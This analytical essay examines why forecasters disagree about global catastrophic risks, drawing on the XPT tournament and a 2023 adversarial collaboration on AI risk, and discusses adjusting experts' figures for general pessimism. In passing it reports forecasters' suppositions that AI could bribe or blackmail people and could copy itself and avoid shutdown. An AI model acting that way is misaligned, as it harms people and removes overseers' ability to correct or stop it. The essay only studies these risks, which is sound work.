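Even if everyone handled small probabilities correctly, people would still disagree about how dangerous the world is. Temperament may explain some of that disagreement, if anxious people expect more disasters of every kind. People may also disagree about how the world changes, with some expecting sudden upheaval and others expecting slow change that leaves time to react. Either difference could shift many estimates at once, but only the difference in temperament is pessimism in the everyday sense.

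### The case for temperament

After the XPT, and again after a follow-up project in 2023, forum commenters suggested that people who worry about AI score higher on neuroticism and openness, two of the "Big Five" personality traits. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, and openness includes curiosity and a taste for unusual ideas. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the follow-up argued that neuroticism acts as a standing belief that the world is dangerous, and that openness makes people more willing to consider strange and unsettling arguments, such as the argument that AI will end humanity.

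The commenter was trying to explain why worried and unworried participants disagreed much more about 2100 than about the next few years, and why long discussion hardly changed their views. Personality is stable, so it could explain why discussion had so little effect. It could also explain the larger disagreement about 2100 if forecasters have so little evidence about that period that they fall back on a general sense of whether terrible things are common or rare.

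Neuroticism should raise a person's estimates for every danger, including supervolcanoes, so it is a better candidate than openness for a general pessimism factor. Openness should matter most for unfamiliar dangers such as AI, and much less for nuclear war, which people can take seriously without accepting a strange argument.

Nobody appears to have compared catastrophe forecasters' estimates with their scores on a personality questionnaire. The organisers of the follow-up had only impressions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics spent longer on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a lot by email, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried participants were more open. Neither impression concerns neuroticism, and the sceptics' diligence may reflect practice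 as much as personality, because most of them were superforecasters, who are used to working hard on forecasting questions.

The commenter's "standing belief" resembles what psychologists call primal world beliefs, which are beliefs about what sort of place the world is as a whole. *Testing If Primal World Beliefs Reflect Experiences* lists 26 of them, including the beliefs that the world is safe and that people get what they deserve. In the two studies reported in *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness*, people who saw the world as safe, improvable, just and inclined to heal were less likely to become anxious or depressed after very bad experiences. In theory, such beliefs matter more in more uncertain situations, which would make them relevant to forecasts for 2100. But the studies concerned people's own distress, not the probability they gave to any event.

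Better evidence for the temperament hypothesis would link neuroticism, anxiety or dispositional optimism (a general tendency to expect things to turn out well) to people's estimates of the risk of global catastrophes. A link with personal risks, like those in the Finnish survey, would not be enough, because someone can worry constantly about illness and still think humanity is very hard to wipe out.

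### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

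The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person summarised the other's views.

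The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, and one of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%.

In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' median estimates were 32% and 1%, so the dispute was not only about whether a few people would survive.

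### What they disagreed about

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The concerned participants gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

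The sceptics thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies would be slow to adopt new systems. The concerned participants expected AI to speed up AI research and thought an AI wouldn't need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

They also disagreed about the burden of proof. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century. The concerned group thought it was more extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves, given that humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

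One participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose a sceptic, reasoning from default-success, thinks extinction requires four things to go wrong, and gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A concerned forecaster, reasoning from default-failure, might think survival requires four things to go right, and give each a 95% chance. The chance of all four is then 0.95⁴, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of extinction. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the groups' final medians. Someone who is very confident in every safeguard can therefore still reach a high estimate because of how they set up the problem.

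Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that these are differences in worldview that go beyond AI. One reader of the institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it with theory, however they usually think. Both objections are fair, because the project shows how the two groups reasoned about AI, and it is a guess that they reason the same way about other subjects.

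The groups also disagreed about how people would respond to danger. The sceptics thought warning signs would appear in time and people would act on them, whereas the concerned group thought commercial and political incentives would push developers to carry on. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps because of cost or a joint decision to hold back.

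### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
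| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the institute's headline figures of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The other rows add up to about 40% for both groups because these are medians, which need not sum to 100%.) The sceptics are not optimists about AI, since they think it has a 30% chance of doing humanity severe harm.

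The most telling result is that the sceptics are more pessimistic than the concerned group about the years after 2100. They put about 32% on severe harm in that period, and the concerned group about 4%. Part of this difference arises because the concerned group had already put 35% on the years before 2100, which left less for later. But if we suppose that no such harm has happened by 2100, the sceptics' figures still imply a 35% chance of it later (32 divided by 92.4), compared with 6% for the concerned group (4 divided by 65).

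This is a problem for the temperament hypothesis, especially the commenter's version. If personality matters most when forecasters have little concrete information, it should matter more for the year 2800 than for 2080, so an optimistic temperament should have kept the sceptics' later estimates low too. A disagreement about timing explains the figures more easily. The concerned group expects one dangerous transition this century, after which humanity is either ruined or fairly safe, while the sceptics expect the danger to build slowly and last for centuries.

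The result has weaknesses, though. The organisers chose the groups for their extreme views on this century, and groups chosen that way will usually differ less on any other question. Selection could therefore explain why the gap shrank, but not easily why it reversed. With 11 people on each side, a few unusual answers could move a median a long way. The sceptics were also still somewhat more hopeful about the thousand years as a whole. They gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes, which was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave.

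The two groups may also have been thinking of different harms. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of AI extinction before 2100 (deliberate, accidental and through human misuse) add up to 15.5%, or over two-fifths of their 35%. The sceptics' add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause the large fall in well-being, against the concerned group's 2%. So the sceptics expected harm to be milder as well as later, though a cheerful temperament could still partly explain why they thought extinction so unlikely.

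A defender of the hypothesis could also reply that people worry about dangers they can imagine facing, not about those in the year 2800. That may be true, but it would make temperament a tendency to worry only about near dangers.

### Forecasts for 2030

Estimates for good outcomes also help distinguish the two explanations, because someone who expects rapid change should give higher probabilities to big changes of every kind, and a pessimist only to bad ones. The project's forecasts for 2030 offer a rough test.

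| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| Technology and communications firms make up over 70% of the S&P 500 | 20% | 1% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia fight a declared war for a year or more | 11.5% | 2% |
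| China and Taiwan fight | 30% | 25% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% |

The concerned group gave higher chances to war between major powers, as general pessimists would. But they also gave higher chances to strong growth and safety testing, and to both a huge technology boom and a collapse in AI investment. Across all 37 questions, their median was higher on 30, lower on four and equal on three. This looks more like expecting large changes in general than expecting bad ones, though a habit of giving unlikely events higher probabilities would produce much the same pattern.

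These forecasts call for caution because participants spent only about ten minutes on most of them. The sceptics gave a 15% chance that the US would adopt at least four of 12 listed AI policies by 2030. When the organisers asked them to spend about an hour on a stricter version that required five of the policies, their median was 50%. The organisers also chose questions that might explain the disagreement over AI, so the list is not a fair sample of good and bad events.

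The table also suggests that the two groups saw the near future differently. One of the questions most relevant to AI risk was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group put the probability at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning the answer to even this question, one of the best they identified, would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents over existential catastrophe.

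### Why argument changed so little

Either temperament or a different picture of how the world changes could explain the lack of movement. It is hard to argue a person out of being anxious. People's pictures of how history works also change slowly, and a few weeks of discussion give them little new evidence about whether technological change is usually gradual. In addition, the organisers had picked people with firm and opposing views, who may be harder to persuade than most.

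Evidence should separate the explanations better than argument does. If the sceptics' estimates are low because they believe dangerous AI is far off, signs of dangerous AI should raise them a lot. The sceptics predicted such a rise. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe would be 1% if evaluators found the three abilities by 2030, ten times what it would be otherwise. But people can be wrong about how they will react. The concerned participants generally expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some later lowered them because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

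Whom people trust seems to matter too. The concerned group's median would be 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and 32% if they did not. The sceptics' median would be 0.1% either way, but it would be 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, and 0.02% if not. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Even so, if people take their views on several dangers from the same people they trust, their estimates for those dangers will move together even if they don't differ in temperament.

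### What a picture of change leaves unexplained

Different views of the pace of change explain much of the disagreement about AI among these 22 people. They explain less of the wider pattern in the XPT, because they can't account for the link between estimates for AI and for natural disasters. That link must come from something else, such as beliefs about how fragile civilisation is, habits in using numbers, or temperament.

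The collaboration's results don't show which explanation is right, because nearly all its questions were about AI. A question about supereruptions in the thousand-year survey would have been a useful check, since temperament should affect the answers for every period and views about the pace of technology should not.

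## Which end of the range is closer to the truth?

If one group's estimates are ten times another's, at least one group is wrong by a factor of three or more. A shared factor doesn't show which group that is, and both groups may be wrong in opposite directions.

The XPT's experts and superforecasters could also be wrong in the same direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the true answer need not lie between the two groups' estimates. If people can't tell one in a million from one in a trillion, for instance, both groups' figures may be too high. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes such forecasts more harshly, arguing that a probability carries no authority by itself.

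Waiting won't settle the matter either. The median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI specialists and 2.13% among superforecasters, so both groups thought it more likely that none would happen, with probabilities of 88% and about 98%. If none does, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.11 to 1. Any earlier answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as what kind of person joins each group.

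### Who becomes an expert

Clancy thinks that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are especially likely to study them, and so to become domain experts. He sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would enter forecasting tournaments or do well in them.

He adds that the two groups get different feedback. A superforecaster who is too optimistic in general will lose points on ordinary questions and can adjust. A researcher who studies engineered pandemics may go a whole career without finding out whether their estimates were too high. Clancy points out that his figures date from after the two groups had exchanged arguments, so it is less likely that the experts knew of routes to disaster that the superforecasters had never considered.

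If generally pessimistic people tend to become experts, experts should also give higher estimates than superforecasters for natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.004%, and that the superforecasters' figure was virtually identical. Before the tournament he had thought that experts might be more worried about everything, and he took this result as evidence that they were not.

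The agreement is not decisive, because scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and both pessimists and optimists can easily look them up. But the agreement makes a narrower kind of selection more plausible. People unusually worried about AI may go into AI safety, and people unusually worried about pandemics into biosecurity, without being pessimistic about other dangers. The experts' estimates for their own subjects could then still be too high.

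The tournament's participants were also self-selected. Karger suggested that some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather spend the time preventing disasters. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Both absences would make the tournament's two groups look more alike than experts and superforecasters in general. Karger was less concerned about the missing experts because the XPT's expert estimates resemble those from earlier surveys.

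### What short-range tournaments reward

Selection may also bias superforecasters toward low estimates. Questions in short-range tournaments are often about whether something will change within a year or two, and usually it doesn't. A forecaster who strongly expects things to stay the same will tend to score well, and may become a superforecaster partly for that reason. The same expectation could lead them badly astray about an event with no precedent.

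This instinct did well on the XPT's short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

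Forecasters also get little corrective feedback on rare events. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true chance is 1%. Her estimates are ten times too low, but there is a 37% chance that none of the events will happen and her record will look perfect. Even if one happens, she can reasonably call it bad luck, because her forecasts implied about a 10% chance of at least one.

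The tournament's designers were aware of this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise with probabilities below 1% and learn to tell stable systems from unstable ones that could quickly slip out of control. This would help them judge AI risk, since much of the dispute is about whether people would notice and correct problems in time.

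A good record on elections and gold prices is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy over the next 80 years than Clancy's argument requires. But that is no reason to trust the experts, who have no practice forecasting human extinction either. Karger said that people might reasonably prefer the experts if they think AI is changing so fast that only those at the frontier can follow it. However, the two sides also disagree about how fast AI is progressing.

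### Predicting what others will say

Clancy also relies on intersubjective accuracy and reports how estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100 differed between the best and worst predictors.

| Group | Fifth best at predicting others | Fifth worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Among superforecasters, the worst predictors' estimate was about 18 times as high as the best predictors', and among experts it was 29 times as high. Both gaps are much larger than the sixfold gap between the median superforecaster and the median expert. Clancy thinks the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, so he counts their low estimates as evidence for the low end of the range.

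Some experimental evidence supports using predictions of this kind. Karger described a study to Rodriguez and Harris in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. A third had no financial incentive, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for being close to the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

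But the study used questions on which superforecasters have a good record, so predicting their answers is a good way to get near the truth. Nobody knows whether their answers about extinction are any good, so predicting those well may show only that a participant knows what superforecasters think. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommended treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies" for ordinary accuracy. They would trust a measure only if it had proved useful, for example by predicting events that researchers can check.

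### People who assume that others agree with them

People often assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call projection or the false consensus effect. In *Do we know others' visual liking?*, Niimi and Watanabe (2014) asked people to rate how much they liked objects such as cars and chairs, and then to predict other participants' average ratings. The predictions matched the average no better than the participants' own ratings did, and they were closer to those ratings than to other people's.

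Projection, or using one's own attitudes to predict other people's, helps people with typical opinions and misleads people with unusual ones. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy: The Pros and Cons of Projection* (Hoch, 1987) describes the standard assumption that people project too much and so predict others badly, but it also covers the benefits.

In the invented example below, seven forecasters estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. None of them knows anything about the others, so each predicts that the group's median will equal their own estimate. The actual median is 1%.

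| Own estimate, also used as the prediction | Error in percentage points | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 29 | 1.5 |

When errors are measured in percentage points, the four forecasters with the lowest estimates are the four best predictors, and the one with the highest estimate is by far the worst. This pattern comes partly from the scale, because an estimate can be at most one percentage point below a median of 1% but up to 99 points above it. In orders of magnitude, the most optimistic forecaster does worst. An analyst who looked only at percentage points might conclude that people who understand others worry less, even though none of the forecasters in the table understands other people.

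The errors would also be the same whatever the true risk of extinction was. If it were 10%, the forecaster who said 10% would be right about extinction and still among the worst at predicting the other forecasters' answers. If the organisers had recruited a more worried group with a median of 10%, that forecaster would have been the best at predicting its answers.

Projection could explain much of the XPT result. The worst predictors' estimates, 7% among superforecasters and 32% among experts, were far above their groups' medians of 1% and 6%. The best-predicting experts' estimate of 1.1% almost exactly matched the superforecasters' median, one of the figures participants had to predict. Projection may also have been strongest among the most worried participants. Earlier research cited in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* found that people with minority opinions overestimate agreement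 with themselves more than others do. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

The best superforecasters' figure of 0.4% is harder to explain by projection alone. If all the superforecasters had assumed that others agreed with them, the best predictors should have had estimates near the group's median of 1%. The best predictors may have understood the arguments better. But they made up only a fifth of the superforecasters, about 18 people, and their estimates varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

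Researchers could test for projection by asking participants to predict each other's answers on subjects where worried people hold ordinary views, such as the price of solar panels. If the worried participants predicted well on those subjects and badly only on extinction, projection would be the likely cause. If they predicted badly on everything, Clancy's interpretation would look stronger.

### The questions with known answers

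A better test is whether people's forecasts came true. Little such evidence existed when Clancy wrote his report. He cites a 2023 survey by Rhys, in which academics and superforecasters forecast the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters gave better ranges for the likely results.

Clancy also uses a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman and colleagues, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Adding up the low ends of their ranges gives 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints give 2.75, and the high ends give 5.4. Apparently only one attack happened, which is weak evidence for the lower estimates. If attacks happen independently, the chance of one attack or none is 24% with an expected total of 2.75 and about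 3% with an expected total of 5.4.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the XPT's forecasts on 38 questions with outcomes known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

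The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave in 2022 to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
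| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but on each of the four questions the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depend on how quickly AI systems improved, so together they probably don't favour the experts much more than a single question does. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

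The experts also expected more change in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, but a general tendency among experts to expect rapid technological change would explain why they were closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology.

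The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were therefore not clearly more or less worried than the rest, which greatly weakens Clancy's argument from track records.

A weak relationship between forecasting skill and worry could still have gone unnoticed. Luck affects accuracy scores, especially when people who disagree about the long run give similar short-range forecasts. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of −0.3 would show up as about −0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone could produce a correlation of that size.

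### Why a missed benchmark is not a missed catastrophe

The fact that superforecasters underestimated AI progress doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger from AI. For AI to kill a tenth of humanity, it would have to do more than score well on exams. People would also have to give dangerous systems enough power to do harm, and efforts to control those systems would have to fail. The benchmark results provide little evidence about how likely either of these is.

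The XPT forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement was about these later steps. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, while the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts thought an AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought this would happen by 2050. The two groups differed much more over economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

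Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. Their median for extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. If all the risk they saw came from such AI, they must have thought it had about a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. If the benchmark results persuaded them to raise that chance to 80%, their estimate of extinction would rise to 0.8%, more than three times the original but well below the experts' 2%.

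The next set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 on the pace of progress, but it will again be weak evidence about whether such AI is likely to kill people.

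### Extreme views about the distant future

The XPT participants most concerned about AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long run. If Karger and colleagues are right that people look for evidence more one-sidedly when they don't expect embarrassing feedback, these long-run forecasts deserve less trust than the same people's forecasts for the next few years.

The explanation would also apply to sceptics, who won't face embarrassment in 2100 either. A superforecaster who thinks that predictions of doom always fail can look for past examples as selectively as a worried researcher looks for signs of danger. Low estimates may also seem less extreme than they are. In the tournament's raw data on extinction by AI, the lowest estimates were further from the median, in ratio terms, than the highest. The 95th percentile was 37 times the median, while the median was about 11,000 times the 5th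 percentile of the non-zero estimates.

Consistent beliefs about growth could also produce the pattern without any bias. One forecaster might expect some measure of AI's influence on the world to grow by 3% a year, and another might expect 6%. After two years, their predictions would differ by only 6%, so a short-range question would barely separate them. Over 78 years, the first would expect a tenfold increase and the second a 94-fold increase. Karger similarly said in his interview that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start.

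If people's estimates for 2100 are extreme because they expect no feedback, expecting to defend their reasoning to a critical audience should make those estimates more moderate. If the estimates come from a belief in compounding growth, having to defend them should make little difference, and forecasts for the years between now and 2100 should drift apart steadily, with the disagreement becoming visible well before 2100.

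### Odds of three to one

Clancy gives about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts, especially about extinction. He is mainly concerned with biological risk, where his odds may be reasonable. For AI, they look too generous to the superforecasters, whose short-term AI forecasts have been less accurate than the experts' and whose advantage in intersubjective accuracy may be partly an artefact.

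Even if Clancy's odds are right, the risk to plan for is well above the superforecasters' figure, because the experts' estimates are so much higher that even a 25% chance they are right accounts for most of the weighted average. For extinction by an engineered pathogen, giving 75% weight to the superforecasters' 0.01% and 25% to the experts' 1% produces an average of about 0.26%, or 26 times the superforecasters' estimate. The same calculation for extinction by AI gives about 1%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

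## How should a reader treat an expert's AI figure?

Readers usually see estimates of AI risk one at a time. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Readers can't tell from that figure alone whether he worries about AI in particular or about catastrophes in general.

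Suppose two forecasters on a panel, A and B, both estimate a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

| Cause | Panel median | A | A ÷ median | B | B ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 12% | 4 | 12% | 4 |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 12% | 3 | 4% | 1 |
| Pathogen | 1% | 4% | 4 | 1% | 1 |
| Natural causes | 0.05% | 0.15% | 3 | 0.05% | 1 |

A's general level is the geometric mean of A's ratios to the median for the three dangers other than AI, which is the cube root of 3 × 4 × 3, or about 3.3. A's AI estimate is 4 times the median, so the AI-specific part is 4 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.2. B's general level is 1, which leaves an AI-specific part of 4. B therefore disagrees with the panel about AI in particular, while A disagrees with it about all four dangers, and only slightly more about AI than about the rest.

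### Taking out the general level

Fully removing the effect of general pessimism means dividing A's 12% estimate by 3.3. Removing half of the effect on the log scale means dividing by the square root of 3.3, which is about 1.8.

| How much of the general level to remove | A's AI figure | B's AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| Half | 6.6% | 12% |
| All | 3.6% | 12% |

The 3.6% is roughly what A would answer if A's general level matched the panel's, not an estimate of the true risk. B's 12% stays the same in every row, but it could still be wrong. B may know something about AI that the panel doesn't, or may have an exaggerated fear of AI alone.

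The calculation also assumes that AI estimates respond to general pessimism as strongly as estimates of other risks do. If they responded only half as strongly, removing the full effect of pessimism would divide the expert's figure by 1.8, giving 6.6%.

Three answers are also a noisy measure of a person's general level. A may have particular reasons for worrying about pathogens, or may have typed 12% for nuclear war carelessly. Suppose the general level accounts for 40% of the variation in each estimate, with equal loadings. On the log scale, the best guess for A's general level is then only two-thirds of the level calculated from the three answers. This lowers the multiplier from 3.3 to 2.2, and full removal gives 5.4%. With answers on ten other dangers instead of three, the fraction would rise to 87%.

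### Bias, number habits and knowledge

How far a reader should lower A's AI figure depends on why A's estimates are generally high. If A is simply gloomy, the general elevation is an error and the reader should remove it. The reader should also remove it if A tends to use higher numbers than the panel to express the same belief, because dividing by 3.3 then makes A's figures comparable with the panel's.

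If A's estimates are instead high because A has studied food supplies more closely than the other panellists, removing the general level would throw away the best-informed part of A's forecast. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that correlated beliefs about risk might similarly come from different views of how fragile the world is, or of whether regulators generally respond well. Such a view counts as knowledge only if it is right.

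The next table compares the three versions of A's figure with the truth in two possible cases. A's general level is mostly bias in the first row and mostly knowledge in the second.

| True risk of AI catastrophe | No removal (12%) | Half removal (6.6%) | Full removal (3.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 times too high | 2.2 times too high | 1.2 times too high |
| 10% | 1.2 times too high | 1.5 times too low | 2.8 times too low |

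Half removal has the smallest worst error of the three choices, though it is not the best in either row. It is a reasonable default for someone who has no idea where A's general level comes from.

A reader with some idea of how much of the variation in people's general levels reflects knowledge can do better. If that share is a quarter, and knowledge and error are unrelated, the adjustment with the smallest expected squared error on the log scale removes three-quarters of an expert's departure from the average level. For A that gives 4.9%. But nobody has measured the share, and the evidence about which forecasters are biased conflicts across dangers. Anyone who publishes an adjusted figure should therefore state the assumption behind it, and preferably also give the fully adjusted 3.6% and the unadjusted 12%.

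### Ratios between one person's estimates

If a disposition multiplies all of a person's estimates by the same number, the ratio of any two of those estimates needs no adjustment, because that number cancels.

| Comparison | Panel medians | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ÷ nuclear war | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| AI ÷ pathogen | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| AI ÷ natural causes | 60 | 80 | 240 |

A's ratios are close to the panel's, while each of B's is four times as large. So A and B would give different advice to a foundation with a fixed budget that wants to know which danger is most likely. B would rank AI well ahead of nuclear war, and A would rate the two as equally likely. Dividing all of A's estimates by 3.3, or by any other factor, would not change A's answer.

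One such ratio is AI's share of all catastrophic risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute calculated for its expert panel. If we add up the invented estimates as a rough total, AI makes up 43% of A's catastrophic risk and 70% of B's, even though their AI figures are identical.

Dividing one of a person's estimates by another cancels out their general pessimism only if both risks have the same loading on the general factor. Suppose this pessimism multiplies their AI estimate by ten but, because of a lower loading, multiplies their estimate for natural causes by only 3.2. The ratio of the AI estimate to the natural-causes estimate is then still about three times too high. For large probabilities, it is again better to use odds.

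More seriously, ratios can't set a total budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He calculates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

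Under the same valuation, the adjustment makes a large difference. If an AI catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, A's 12% means a 1.2% chance of death for the average person, and avoiding that risk would be worth about $120,000 per person. At the adjusted 3.6%, the value falls to about $36,000. Both figures are crude, because many people alive today will die of something else before 2100. The ratio between A's AI and nuclear estimates is 1 in both cases, so it can't help a reader choose between the two values.

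### Why a larger panel may not help

A natural response to one person's doubtful estimate is to ask more people. This works well against random error. If some panellists guess too high and others too low, their mistakes tend to cancel.

A shared level doesn't cancel if it affected who joined the panel. In the one-factor model, leaving random errors aside,

expected log estimate of the panel = typical level + loading × members' average shared level

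Suppose the typical estimate in the whole profession is 3%, the loading is 1, and the people who join the panel have an average shared level of 0.5 on the base-10 log scale. The panel's expected geometric average is then about 9.5%, however many members it has, because the formula doesn't include panel size. The next table assumes that individual answers have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude around that average.

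| Panel size | Expected average | Typical range from chance (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.6% to 19.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7.5% to 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.8% to 10.2% |

The larger panel gives a more precise estimate, but only of what this kind of person thinks. With ten members, the profession's 3% is not far outside the range, so a reader would at least know to be careful. With a thousand members, 3% looks firmly excluded.

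A panel can lean pessimistic simply because pessimists are more likely to respond. For example, half a profession might have a shared level of +0.5 and the other half −0.5. If 30% of the first half answer a survey but only 10% of the second, the overall response rate is 20%, and three-quarters of the answers come from the more pessimistic half. The respondents' average shared level is then 0.25, which raises the panel's figure by a factor of 1.8.

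A panel can also attract people who are worried about AI but not about other risks. In that case, the AI-specific part of their estimates doesn't average out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI was in the 40–60% band. The question came from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which AI researchers had given a median of 5%. The paper lists self-selection as one likely reason for the gap, along with a change to the wording, the use of answer bands and the two years between the surveys. It is unclear whether the attendees were also unusually worried about other risks.

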